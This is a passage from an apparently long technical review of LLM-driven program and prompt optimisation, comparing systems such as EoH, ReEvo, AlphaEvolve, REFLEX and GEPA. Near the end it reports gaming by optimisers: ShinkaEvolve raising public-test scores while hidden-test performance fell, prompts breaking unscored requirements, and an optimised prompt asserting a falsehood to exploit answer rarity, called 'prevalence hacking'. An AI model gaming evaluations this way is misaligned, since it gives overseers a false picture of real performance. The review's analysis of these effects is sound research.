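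Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *PathWise*, provide another comparison, because they ran both FunSearch and EoH as baselines for their own system. Each had 500 evaluations and three runs per setting. The task was to write rules for building a short route through a set of cities. With 50 cities, the routes were longer than the best possible by these amounts:

| Model | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|
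| GPT-4o-mini | 13.45% | 16.09% |
| GPT-5-nano, low reasoning | 12.35% | 12.19% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 11.15% | 11.73% |

FunSearch beat EoH with the same two of the three models at both 100 and 200 cities. On a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, EoH matched or beat FunSearch every time, but never by more than 0.07 percentage points. The systems differ in more than their use of descriptions, but these results make it hard to believe that storing descriptions brings a large benefit on every problem.

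The most likely explanation of the conflict seems to be that descriptions drift over long searches and the models have limited ability to implement them, since this fits the failures that Weindel and Heckel observed. EoH probably exaggerates the benefit of descriptions because its code-only version is weak. Running EoH's five prompts on the codes problem, with both short and long budgets, would do much to resolve the conflict.

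### PathWise and the history of a candidate

Each entry in PathWise's graph contains a program, a description of its algorithm, a score, the descriptions and scores of the program's parents, and a *derivation rationale*. The rationale is the instruction used to produce the program by changing or combining its parents. Later prompts can therefore include how a program was derived as well as what it does.

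In each step, one model call (the policy) reads the current entries, selects some parents and writes the derivation rationale. Another, which Gungordu and colleagues call the world model, receives the parents and the rationale and writes a new program with its description. The policy makes two such proposals per step, and the world model writes two programs for each. The loop scores all four programs and adds the best one to the graph. Two critics, also model calls, then comment on the choice of parents and on the code, and these comments go into the next step's prompts.

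The derivation rationale is more likely than most rationales to describe the program faithfully, because the world model had it in its prompt when it wrote the code. The model could still have ignored parts of it, and the rationale doesn't show why the policy chose that instruction over another.

Gungordu and colleagues never removed the derivation rationale on its own, so its contribution remains unknown. They did remove the critics, in five runs with GPT-5-nano. On routes through 20 cities, the average gap rose from 6.08% to 8.51% without the critic of the policy and to 11.73% without either critic. PathWise also inserts stock phrases into its prompts at random to encourage variety. These phrases contain no information about any candidate, yet removing them raised the gap to 8.52%, about as much as removing the critic of the policy.

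### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The new system evolves whole files of code instead of single functions, uses stronger models, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In the paper's example, the model is asked to improve an image classifier. It first writes a paragraph of reasons for its changes, including that a larger network will learn more complex features, and then lists its edits to the code.

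That paragraph can influence the edits that follow it, but the loop doesn't seem to keep it. The published outline of the algorithm adds only the new program and its evaluation results to the database, and the sample prompt shows earlier programs with scores but no explanations. In this respect AlphaEvolve is closer to Weindel and Heckel's summary version than to EoH.

A system that stores "only code" can still pass on rationales, including wrong ones, through comments in the code. In a program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find faster matrix multiplication, one comment recommends a smaller starting scale for the random initial values. The next comment reads "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", and the code below them multiplies the scale by 0.2. The program went through 15 rounds of changes, so the comments may date from different rounds. At least one of them describes the code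 poorly, but a poor comment doesn't lower the program's score.

AlphaEvolve can also store general instructions that a model has written for future prompts, and it evolves them in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues found that results on matrix multiplication got worse without these instructions. They also tested the effects of evolution, background context, whole-file editing and model size, but not the effect of the reasons given before each edit. They write that the benefits of summarising good programs in natural language, as another system does, need more investigation at AlphaEvolve's scale.

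The open systems that followed vary in how much text they keep. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) stores any written feedback from the evaluator with each program. At regular intervals, a model also summarises recent programs, looks for strategies that the good ones share, and writes recommendations that go into later prompts. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result on a circle-packing problem with only 150 samples, and Lange and colleagues partly credit these notes. But they didn't test the search without the notes; their ablations cover the choice of parents, the choice of models and a filter against near-duplicate programs.

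*EvoMem* (2026) extends the idea from one search to many. After a search ends, it stores advice about useful changes. During later searches, it retrieves a few relevant pieces and presents them to the model as suggestions it may ignore. Reusing the advice reportedly sped up or improved some later runs, but this result doesn't show how often it made no difference.

Search systems could keep a better record of what they have already tried. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same search. Some of this repetition is harmless, since a common line such as an import can come and go for good reasons. But it appeared in nearly every run, and written lessons apparently don't prevent it, since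 GEPA's changes draw on them.

Pelleriti and colleagues also sorted the edits by type. Adjustments to numerical settings were the most common, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score. A design description is probably more useful for structural changes, because a sentence can describe a new structure but gives little help in choosing between values such as 0.18 and 0.21.

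*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* describes a method that records edits without using a language model. The method compares each program with its parent, lists the components that the edit added, removed or changed, and stores this list with the resulting change in every metric. The record uses only existing evaluation results, and it can't become abstract as a model's description can. But it contains no reasons, so the next model has to work out why the change helped.

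## Reflections that compare scored programs

Some systems use a separate step to work out why a change helped. After the evaluator has scored two or more programs, a model reads them and writes down what seems to have made the better one score higher. The loop then adds this text to the prompt for the next program.

A ranking gives the model little evidence of why one program beat another. In the packing example, the second rule beat best fit on a stream of four items. It differs from best fit by not leaving gaps between 5 and 20 and by choosing the earliest roomy bin instead of the fullest. Either difference could explain the two scores, so a model that picks one is relying on prior knowledge of packing.

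### Hints from pairs of programs

ReEvo, the system that Ye and colleagues built, stores programs without descriptions and keeps its reflections separately. Each round has five steps:

1. The loop picks pairs of working programs at random, avoiding pairs with identical scores.
2. A model compares each pair and writes the short hint described earlier, called the short-term reflection.
3. A model writes a new program from the pair and the hint.
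4. A model combines the new hints with the previous summary into a new summary of fewer than 50 words. This is the long-term reflection.
5. A model writes several variations on the best program so far, guided by the summary.

The prompt in step 2 gives the ranking of the two programs but not their scores, so the model can't tell a 1% improvement from a 50% one. The ranking may also be due to chance, since many of these programs guide randomised searches, whose results vary from run to run. If the "worse" program scored lower only by chance, any reason the model finds for the difference is false. The prompt also asks for hints for better programs, and the model can give a good hint without having identified why one program scored higher.

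### What removing the reflections costs

Ye and colleagues tested the reflections on the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They used 100 cities. Each candidate program rated how promising every link between two cities was, and simulated ants then built tours by choosing links at random, with a bias towards those rated more promising. The prompts named the problem in one setting and hid it in the other, using terms such as "edge attributes" instead of distances so that the model couldn't just recall a published method. The table gives the average tour length, where shorter is better, and its spread.

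| Version | Problem named | Problem hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.40 ± 0.02 | 8.96 ± 0.82 |
| Without short-term reflections | 8.46 ± 0.01 | 9.05 ± 0.83 |
| Without long-term reflections | 8.61 ± 0.21 | 9.32 ± 0.71 |
| Independent samples, no evolution | 8.64 ± 0.13 | 9.74 ± 0.54 |

With the problem hidden, removing the short-term reflections made tours 0.09 longer on average, but the results of each version varied by about 0.8, so a run of the full method could easily do worse than a run without them. If the true averages and spreads were those in the table, an experiment would need about 1,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, compared with about 70 for the long-term reflections. The reflections may have helped, but these results can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

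The results are more consistent when the prompts name the problem. In that setting, the gap for short-term reflections is several times the spread, though it is only 0.7% of the tour length. The gap for long-term reflections is larger, but the version without them varied ten times as much as the full method, and one poor run could explain much of that. Ye and colleagues started the long-term reflection in this setting with two tips of their own, including one to set the ratings of unpromising links to zero. Removing the long-term reflections may have removed these tips too, in which case part of the loss is due to missing human advice.

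A second experiment gives a better idea of what the reflections might be doing. Ye and colleagues had the model move from one program to the next for 40 steps, without selecting the best, on a problem with 50 cities. They did three runs with reflections and three without. The average tour length over all the programs was 12.08 without reflections and 6.53 with them, and the spread fell from 7.15 to 0.60. Successive programs also had more similar scores with reflections. They report this similarity as a "correlation length", and their averages correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.03 without reflections and 0.46 with them.

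Reflections seem to have prevented many very bad programs, which matters most when there is time for only a few attempts. But a reflection could have this effect without being correct, for instance by leading the model to stay close to the better parent. Ye and colleagues allowed only 100 evaluations per search and warn that more could obscure the effect of reflection.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through the same search loop on eight tasks. The models that often made small improvements on the best result so far reached the best final scores, while the novelty of a model's proposals predicted almost nothing about its final score. The first finding is partly true by definition, because a final score is the sum of the improvements along the way. The second is more informative, and it suggests that a reflection that keeps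 a model near a good program may help more than one that inspires a new idea.

Comparisons between whole systems don't show a consistent advantage for reflecting on pairs of programs. In Ye and colleagues' own tests, ReEvo found good programs with fewer evaluations than EoH, which stores design descriptions instead. In *MeEvo*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran both systems five times on each of several problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReEvo did much better than EoH at planning courses for students (655 against 1,254, where lower is better) and somewhat worse at placing wireless sensors (130 against 120). With another model, MIMO-v2.5-Pro, its advantage on course planning almost disappeared (1,239 against 1,273, with spreads above 500).

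### More evidence for the comparison

If a ranking of two programs provides too little information, a loop can supply more evidence. Eureka supplies measurements through its "reward reflection", a script-compiled record of reward components. Removing this record worsened Eureka's results, as described earlier. If the distance component improves steadily while the rotation component stays flat, the robot is learning to approach the object without learning to turn it. In ReEvo, by contrast, a model writes the reflections and has almost no measurements to base them on.

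Another option is to compare more programs at once. *ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes each program by its results on every test problem, then clusters programs that succeed and fail on the same problems and have similar code. A model analyzes a cluster over several turns before proposing changes. It is also given mixed groups, which combine programs from different clusters. Similar programs have fewer differences that could explain a change in score, so comparing them should make the true cause easier to find. Across 14 packing and routing settings, ReVEL did better than ReEvo in eight, tied in three and did worse in three. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping.

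Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH*, tested reflection more directly. The candidates in their system, LB-MCTS, are choices of a machine-learning algorithm and its settings rather than programs. Most new candidates modify an earlier one. After the system evaluates such a change, a language model compares the new settings and score with the old ones and with related past attempts. It writes what worked or failed and what to try next, and the system stores this text with the attempt. Xu and colleagues then switched off only the reflections, keeping the stored settings and scores, so any difference in results should come from the text or from the extra model call that produced it.

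Over ten datasets, the average rank was 1.1 with reflections and 1.7 without. The gap widened after about 110 of the 300 evaluations. If tied versions both count as first, these averages imply that reflection won on seven datasets, lost on one and tied on two. A split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time if the versions were equally good. This is encouraging evidence that reflection can help in a longer search, though ranks don't measure the size of the benefit.

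In MeEvo, a model reflects on the history of the whole search. The method first runs two generations of ordinary evolution, in which the model explains its design choices for each new program. A model then reads these explanations with the scores, the error messages and the best program, and writes a report on whether the search has stalled, which strategies keep failing and what to try instead. The loop generates new programs from that report. Qiu and colleagues compared this method with versions that used only one of the two phases, with five runs each. Lower is better in every column.

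| Version | Routes | Bin packing | Course planning | Sensor placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution only | 5.83 | 205.28 | 1,293.54 | 98.19 |
| Reflection only | 5.83 | 204.80 | 588.50 | 58.40 |
| Both, alternating | 5.72 | 204.28 | 578.16 | 50.80 |

Adding the reflection phase roughly halved the scores on the last two problems, where lower is better. The course-planning figure may exaggerate the improvement, because each student whose study time falls outside the allowed range adds 1,000 to the score. Four such violations across the five evolution-only runs would account for the whole gap. It is also unclear which part of the phase helped, because the reflecting model receives error messages and scores as well as the earlier explanations, and Qiu and colleagues didn't test the phase without the explanations.

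### Credit for measured improvements

None of these loops checks whether a particular reflection led to a better candidate. ReEvo, for example, merges its hints into a summary without recording how the programs generated from them scored, so the model writing the summary can keep a hint just because it sounds sensible.

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) reports measured results for part of this process. The system writes programs that control simple simulated machines, such as a jointed arm that has to swing itself upright. One model, the critic, receives a picture of how the current program behaved, the program's score and a description of the task. It writes a diagnosis listing the failures and their likely causes. A second model, the actor, receives the diagnosis and the program's code, but not the picture, and writes a new program.

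The diagnosis also serves as a search query. REFLEX keeps a library of code snippets, each with a sentence about when to use it and a usefulness rating. A keyword search finds the snippets whose sentences best match the diagnosis, and the actor may use them. After the evaluator has scored the new program, the loop updates the rating of every snippet that the actor reports using:

```
change = new program's score - old program's score
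         (counted as -1 if the new program is invalid)

if change > 0:   rating goes up by the change, at most 1
otherwise:       rating goes down by half the size of the change, at most 0.5
```

New snippets come only from programs that improved on their parents, and each starts with a rating of 1. If the critic writes that the arm swings too weakly and the actor uses a snippet that adds more energy, a gain of 0.3 raises the snippet's rating to 1.3, while a loss of 0.3 would lower it to 0.85. The loop retires a snippet whose rating falls below −1 after at least three retrievals, so a new snippet that produced only invalid programs would last for five uses.

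The critic's wording can affect which snippets the actor sees, but it can't raise a snippet's rating. If a convincing diagnosis leads to a worse program, the snippets lose credit just as they would after a clumsy one. The loop also tracks how much each of its five ways of producing programs has improved scores, and it uses the more successful ones more often. Diagnosis followed by repair is one of the five, so the loop uses it less if it stops improving scores. The loop never rates individual diagnoses, but it discards each one after at most two uses.

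The ratings also have weaknesses. A new program usually differs from its parent in more than the snippet, yet the snippet gets credit for the whole change in score. The loop also relies on the actor's account of which snippets it used, a kind of self-explanation that could be wrong. Because losses count half as much as gains, a snippet that helps and harms equally often, by equal amounts, will slowly gain in rating.

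Wang compared REFLEX with MLES and with a version of REFLEX that had no critic. The version without a critic used the saved model calls to generate more programs, and its actor received only numerical results, not a diagnosis. MLES uses a single model call to look at the picture and write the code. All three systems used the same model and could make up to 100 calls in each of ten runs with matched random seeds. The table gives the median number of calls before a program met the target score.

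| Task | REFLEX | Without the critic | MLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a jointed arm | 13 | 28 | 41 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 46 | 53 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 24 | 43 | 49 |

REFLEX needed about half as many calls as the version without the critic, even counting the critic's calls. The critic uses about 40% of REFLEX's calls, so the loop tests fewer programs. In the spacecraft runs limited to 50 calls, it tested 27 programs, compared with 48 without the critic. On the arm task with a limit of 20 calls, each version solved six of ten runs, so the diagnoses evidently need several rounds to make up for the calls they use.

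Another experiment on the arm task tested whether the content of the diagnosis mattered. Wang gave the critic the right picture, a blank one, or a picture of a different program's behaviour.

| What the critic saw | Average calls to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The right picture | 5.5 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 |
| Another program's picture | 14.7 |
| No critic at all | 10.3 |

The right picture also led to significantly better scores over the course of the search than any alternative. The extra model call can't explain this, because the critic made the same kind of call with a blank picture and the search was hardly faster than without a critic. A diagnosis based on the wrong picture was worse than no diagnosis. These results are good evidence that the diagnoses helped because they described what had happened. They are weaker evidence that the critic had identified the causes, because an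 accurate description of the arm's motion might have been enough for the actor to find a repair. Wang did not have people check whether the diagnoses were correct.

The evidence for the snippet library is more mixed. Wang supplied new searches on the arm task with the two highest-rated snippets from the pendulum task. In all ten runs, the final score was better than when the search started with an empty library. Yet of the 58 programs that used these snippets, 45 were worse than their parents and 13 were better. The library still helped because the evaluator kept the few successes. In a different test on the arm task, Wang found no significant difference between searches with code snippets, with written strategies and with no library. The advantage of REFLEX over the version without a critic therefore probably comes more from the diagnoses than from the ratings, especially since both versions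 kept the library.

### What a reflection would have to explain

Records of what changes during a search show how hard it is to write a correct reflection. In the runs in Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset, most gains came from a few uncommon kinds of edit. The odds of a better score were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient or replaced its core method.

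Edits also rarely made only one change, and about two thirds belonged to more than one category. In one run, the program had to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. A single edit deleted the last phase of the program's search and changed four numbers: how often the search restarted, how many steps it took, its starting temperature and its cooling rate. The score rose by 0.067. A model comparing the two versions can't tell whether the deletion helped, the new numbers helped, or one did harm that the other outweighed.

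Changes to a program's numerical settings can account for more of a search's progress than new algorithmic ideas do. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations for each program. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared, tuning matched or beat the best score the original run eventually reached. A reflection on the later part of such a run might credit a new algorithmic idea, although tuning the earlier program could have reached the same score.

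A program can score higher without solving the problem better. On one programming-contest problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its score on the public tests while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. A reflection could correctly explain the public score and still give bad advice about how to solve the problem.

Models also restore lines they deleted earlier. Half of the restored lines came back within about five rounds, and their share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The proportion of exact copies may be lower than the 30% given earlier, because an appendix also counts lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or blank space. A reflection has to draw on the search's history to warn against repeating a failed idea. A comparison of two current programs usually can't give this warning, since the deleted line may appear in neither, and a 50-word summary has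 little room for a list of failures.

Pelleriti and colleagues classified the edits by what changed in the code, so their figures don't measure how often a model's stated reason for an edit was right. Their replay software could help measure this, because it can rerun a saved program with a component removed or its numbers changed. Suppose a model writes in its reflection that the triangle program improved because a phase was deleted. If that is right, restoring the phase while keeping the new numbers should lower the score. If the score doesn't fall, the model named the wrong cause. Also testing the deletion with the old numbers would show whether the two changes helped only in combination.

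## Written feedback in prompt optimisation, and whether its content matters

In prompt optimisation, the candidate is a prompt. A language model follows it to answer questions with known answers, and the prompt's score is the share the model gets right. An optimiser, which may be the same model, reads some of the answers, writes down what is wrong with them and revises the prompt. It is unusually easy to test whether the content of this feedback matters, because researchers can show the optimiser a false answer key and still score the finished prompt against the true one.

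### Textual gradients

Pryzant and colleagues published ProTeGi, an early method for improving prompts with written feedback, in 2023. A model criticises a prompt based on questions that were answered wrongly, then edits the prompt to address the criticism. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the idea to systems with several components and passes the criticism back through them. Both methods borrow terms from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

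Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, write the analogy out in symbols. A model f receives a question x and a prompt θ, and returns an answer ŷ = f(x; θ). The evaluation L is also text, and in the simplest case it just sets the question, the model's answer and the correct answer side by side. The loop then makes three requests:

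| Request to a model | Counterpart in gradient descent |
|---|---|
| How should the answer change to get a better evaluation? | ∂L/∂ŷ |
| How should the prompt change so that the answer improves in that way? | ∂L/∂θ = ∂ŷ/∂θ × ∂L/∂ŷ |
| Rewrite the prompt using that advice. | θ′ = θ − α × ∂L/∂θ |

Suppose a model is told that Charlie is lying, that Bob says Charlie tells the truth, and that Alice says Bob is lying. Asked whether Alice is telling the truth, the model answers "unknown", but the correct answer is "yes". The reply to the first request might be that the model should have worked forward from Charlie. The reply to the second might be that the prompt should include an instruction to start from the given facts. The third request adds that instruction to the prompt.

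The middle row is the chain rule, a theorem in calculus. Its textual version is one model's guess about how a model would respond to different instructions, with no guarantee that the guess is right. The step size α has no clear textual counterpart. If the analogy holds, false answers should seriously damage a prompt, just as a neural network trained on a false answer key learns to give false answers.

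### How GEPA works

The best-known recent method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It can optimise a system in which several prompts work together, for example one that writes search queries and another that summarises what the search finds. A round goes like this:

1. The loop picks an earlier version of the system as the parent and runs it on three training questions, keeping a record of the reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
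2. The evaluator scores each run and adds a message if it can. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one document, the message lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found.
3. A model reads one of the prompts with these records, scores and messages, and writes a new version of it.
4. The loop runs the new version on the same three questions and discards it unless the average score improves.
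5. If the new version survives, the loop scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool of possible parents.

When the budget runs out, the loop returns the version with the best average on the validation set. The instructions for step 3 tell the model to collect facts about the task and any strategy that worked, and put them in the new prompt. The model isn't told to write a separate diagnosis, so its conclusions about a failure reach later rounds only as instructions in a prompt.

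GEPA picks parents from a Pareto front, which excludes any candidate that another candidate matches on every question and beats on at least one. Suppose the validation set has four questions. Prompt A gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets only question 4, and C gets questions 1 and 2. The loop drops C because A gets the same two questions right and also gets question 3. It keeps A and B, and because A has the top score on three questions and B on one, it picks A as the parent three times out of four and B once. B has the lowest average of the three, but it may contain an idea that A lacks.

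Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights and learns only from scores. It used 24,000 runs per benchmark, compared with an average of 3,936 for GEPA, but scored lower than GEPA on five of the six benchmarks. It scored higher on AIME, a mathematics exam, by 38% to 32%, but the test had only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the gap is equivalent to less than two questions. MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, used about as many runs as GEPA.

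These comparisons test whole systems. GEPA received messages naming the missing documents, while GRPO received only a number, so the evaluator's messages may explain much of the difference even without the model's reflections on them. TextGrad is a closer comparison because it also uses written feedback. GEPA beat it by six points, so something other than having written feedback must account for that lead.

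Some of the improvement may come from how the loop chooses parent prompts. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA improved the average by 12.44 points. When the loop always used the best-scoring candidate as the parent, with the rest of the method unchanged, the gain was 6.05 points. About half of GEPA's gain therefore depended on how it chose parents. Agrawal and colleagues' ablations vary how candidates are chosen and merged, not the reflection, so they don't show how much of either half the loop would have achieved without reflection.

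### The same search without the reflection

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, compared GEPA with a much simpler loop. It shows a model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on validation questions and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The model never reads about a failure, and each proposal starts afresh. With GPT-4.1 mini, the two methods had exactly the same average:

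| Benchmark | GEPA | Generate and select |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 65.00 | 59.00 |
| HoVer (checking claims across documents) | 49.67 | 54.67 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 49.83 | 51.53 |
| PUPA (keeping private details private) | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 64.21 | 59.52 |
| Average | 61.14 | 61.14 |

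With Qwen3-8B, GEPA was 0.4 points ahead of the simpler loop, which used less than half as many runs on average. This near-tie depends partly on a choice Chen made about HoVer. The simpler loop scored only 45.67 there with 620 runs, so Chen gave it 7,068, about as many as GEPA had. With the original score, its average would have been 59.6. Each figure comes from a single optimisation run. The simpler loop also lacks GEPA's Pareto front and step-by-step revision, as well as the reflection.

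The differences between benchmarks are more informative than the tie. GEPA's lead on HotpotQA shrank to 1.33 points when Chen gave the simpler loop 6,120 runs, though with Qwen3-8B the extra runs didn't help. On a task like this, reading where a chain of searches broke down may well be useful. On PUPA, reflection seems to have done some harm. GEPA's long prompt included exceptions drawn from particular training runs that didn't carry over to the test questions, while the simpler loop's prompt had one general rule about removing private details.

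Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, came closer to isolating the effect of reflection. They used the same GEPA-like search throughout and varied what the optimiser could read. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and wrote the prompts. It wrote five new prompts in each of 20 rounds. Each was based on three of the parent prompt's answers or, in some versions, only on the current prompt and a task description. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

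| What the optimiser saw | Average | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original prompt) | 45.9 | 34.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Failures only | 53.9 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| A random mix of answers | 49.6 | 47.3 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| No answers | 50.4 | 46.3 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| No answers, and no small-batch test | 47.3 | 40.8 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 36.7 | 29.5 |

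The third and fourth rows of figures make the cleanest comparison, because both versions tested their new prompts on small batches and kept only those that improved, and they differed only in whether the optimiser had read any of the answers. Reading the answers made no clear difference. The version that did so scored higher on three datasets but 0.8 points lower on average. Removing the small-batch test lowered the score on every dataset, although the HotpotQA difference is noise, since both versions kept the original prompt.

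Showing the optimiser only failures gave the best average, but almost all of the advantage came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy doubled. On the other four datasets, this version gained an average of 1.5 points over the original prompt, compared with 2.5 for the version without answers. Zhou and Cheng suggest that the failures led to better reasoning procedures. Some of the gain could also come from format and length, because the benchmark requires exact answer formats and the scorer fails any response that hits the length limit. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, so another run might give a different ranking.

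### Training on false answers

Melcer and colleagues tested the gradient analogy by corrupting the feedback. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (larger versions of the puzzle about Alice and Bob) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented operators). Each search used 30 training questions and made ten revisions, with three questions per revision.

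In one condition, Melcer and colleagues gave the optimiser an answer key with false answers. For GPQA these were the next option in the list, for Web of Lies random answers, and for arithmetic the true answer plus a random whole number between −10 and 10. Each question kept the same false answer. In another condition, the optimiser received the questions and the model's responses but no answer key. They ran 30 trials of each condition in which every new prompt replaced the old one. They ran another five in which the loop wrote three versions each time, tested them on 50 validation questions, and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt.

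They also made the three requests described above in some searches and a single request for a better prompt in others. The table gives the p-value for each 30-trial comparison, which is the chance of a drop at least as large as the one observed if changing the answers made no difference. Because there were four comparisons per dataset, they counted a drop as significant only if p was below 0.0125.

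| Dataset | False answers, three requests | False answers, one request | No answers, three requests | No answers, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Web of Lies | 0.26 | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

False answers never caused a significant loss of accuracy, while removing the answers did so only on Web of Lies. The five-trial comparisons also showed no significant loss, but each had only a 12% chance of detecting a drop of 0.8 standard deviations from false answers, which is usually considered a large effect. The 30-trial comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a drop that size, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one half as large. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the severe damage that the gradient analogy predicts, but it can't rule out moderate harm.

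Longer training supported the same conclusion. In five trials per dataset, Melcer and colleagues continued for 100 revisions on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on those questions changed little after the first ten revisions, whereas a neural network would have kept fitting them. Training on false answers didn't produce prompts that reproduced those answers. The three-request procedure also did significantly better than the single request in only one comparison, on Web of Lies.

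A false answer can be better than none because it still shows what form an answer should take and signals to the optimiser that something is wrong with the model's response. On Web of Lies, where the model tends to give up and say "unknown", that may be enough to prompt useful advice. Melcer and colleagues mention a similar earlier result, in which worked examples with random answers often helped a model as much as examples with correct ones.

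Melcer and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the feedback mostly leads to general instructions, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to keep the answer within the length limit, and rarely captures a lesson from any one question. An optimiser can produce such instructions without the right answers, and sometimes without any questions. When the researchers asked the model to improve the prompt with no examples, accuracy rose on GPQA and arithmetic. Feedback did better than this on arithmetic and Web of Lies, so reading the responses helped even though the answer key seemed to matter little.

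Other studies have found similar habits in optimised prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) traces a GEPA search that raised a DeepSeek model's validation score on mathematics problems from 0.859 to 0.919 in two reflections. The new rules required the model to put its final answer in a box, prefer exact values to decimals and write multiple-choice answers in a certain way, and they included reminders about particular areas of mathematics. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA. All three produced prompts that led the model to reason before answering, and accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points. But the original instructions required the answer as a structured data object, and 14% to 47% of responses reached a 200-token limit before giving any answer.

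If the gains come mainly from habits like these, the gains should be smaller for models that already have the habits. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that searching for better prompts did not significantly improve the accuracy of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On 190 very hard exam questions, all six optimisation methods tied.

Feedback about a particular candidate can still matter in other kinds of search. In Feedback Descent, chemistry software supplied detailed measurements of each molecule. Lee and colleagues had a model judge whether new molecules more closely followed the true feedback or a scrambled version, and the model chose the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons. A prompt has to work on questions that the optimiser hasn't seen, so details about three training questions are less likely to help.

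### A false instruction that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues traced one very successful prompt for Web of Lies back to its origin. In this search, the optimiser had no access to the correct answers. A critic, another call to the model, scored each response from 0 to 100 and gave its reasons. The loop used the correct answers only to improve the critic's prompt.

The finished prompt had eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested it with each section removed in turn, then tested each section alone, and found that the third was the important one. The third section claims that "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and tells the model to treat any temptation to answer "unknown" as a sign to dig deeper. The claim is false, because some of the puzzles leave a person's truthfulness undetermined.

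The error began with the critic's feedback in the round that produced the first version of this section, when the model had answered "unknown" to every question. For one puzzle, the critic wrote that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth and that careful analysis could prove it. In fact, it was impossible to determine whether one of them was truthful. The optimiser repeated the claim in its advice about the answers and extended it to all puzzles of this kind. In its advice about the prompt, it recommended stressing that the puzzles have definite answers, and the new prompt did so. Within two more revisions, "avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely" had become a warning in capital letters.

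Accuracy rose because the model answers "unknown" far too often and is usually wrong when it does. The critic's feedback was right about this. In searches where the optimiser saw the true answers, it had to allow for puzzles whose answer really is "unknown", so it typically wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. This advice was more correct but less useful, because the model often followed it only in part and still gave up early.

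The benefit depends on how common each answer is. Suppose that a model answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 puzzles and is right about 4 of them. If the prompt forbids "unknown" and the model then solves half of the other 36, it loses 4 correct answers and gains 18. But if "unknown" had been right for 20 of the 40, it would lose 20 and gain 10. In general, if the model is right in a share w of the cases where it answers "unknown", and would solve a share q of the rest when pushed, the ban helps only if

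```
(1 - w) × q  >  w
```

For q = 0.5, this means fewer than a third of its "unknown" answers can be right. The claim that every puzzle has a definite answer is false in both examples, but it is useful only in the one with few undetermined puzzles. Melcer and colleagues call this effect *prevalence hacking*, because the instruction exploits the rarity of one answer. An evaluation can't detect the problem if its questions have the same mix of answers as the training questions. The prompt does work on that mix, but it would give worse results on puzzles with many undetermined cases.

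### Writing more prompts to choose from

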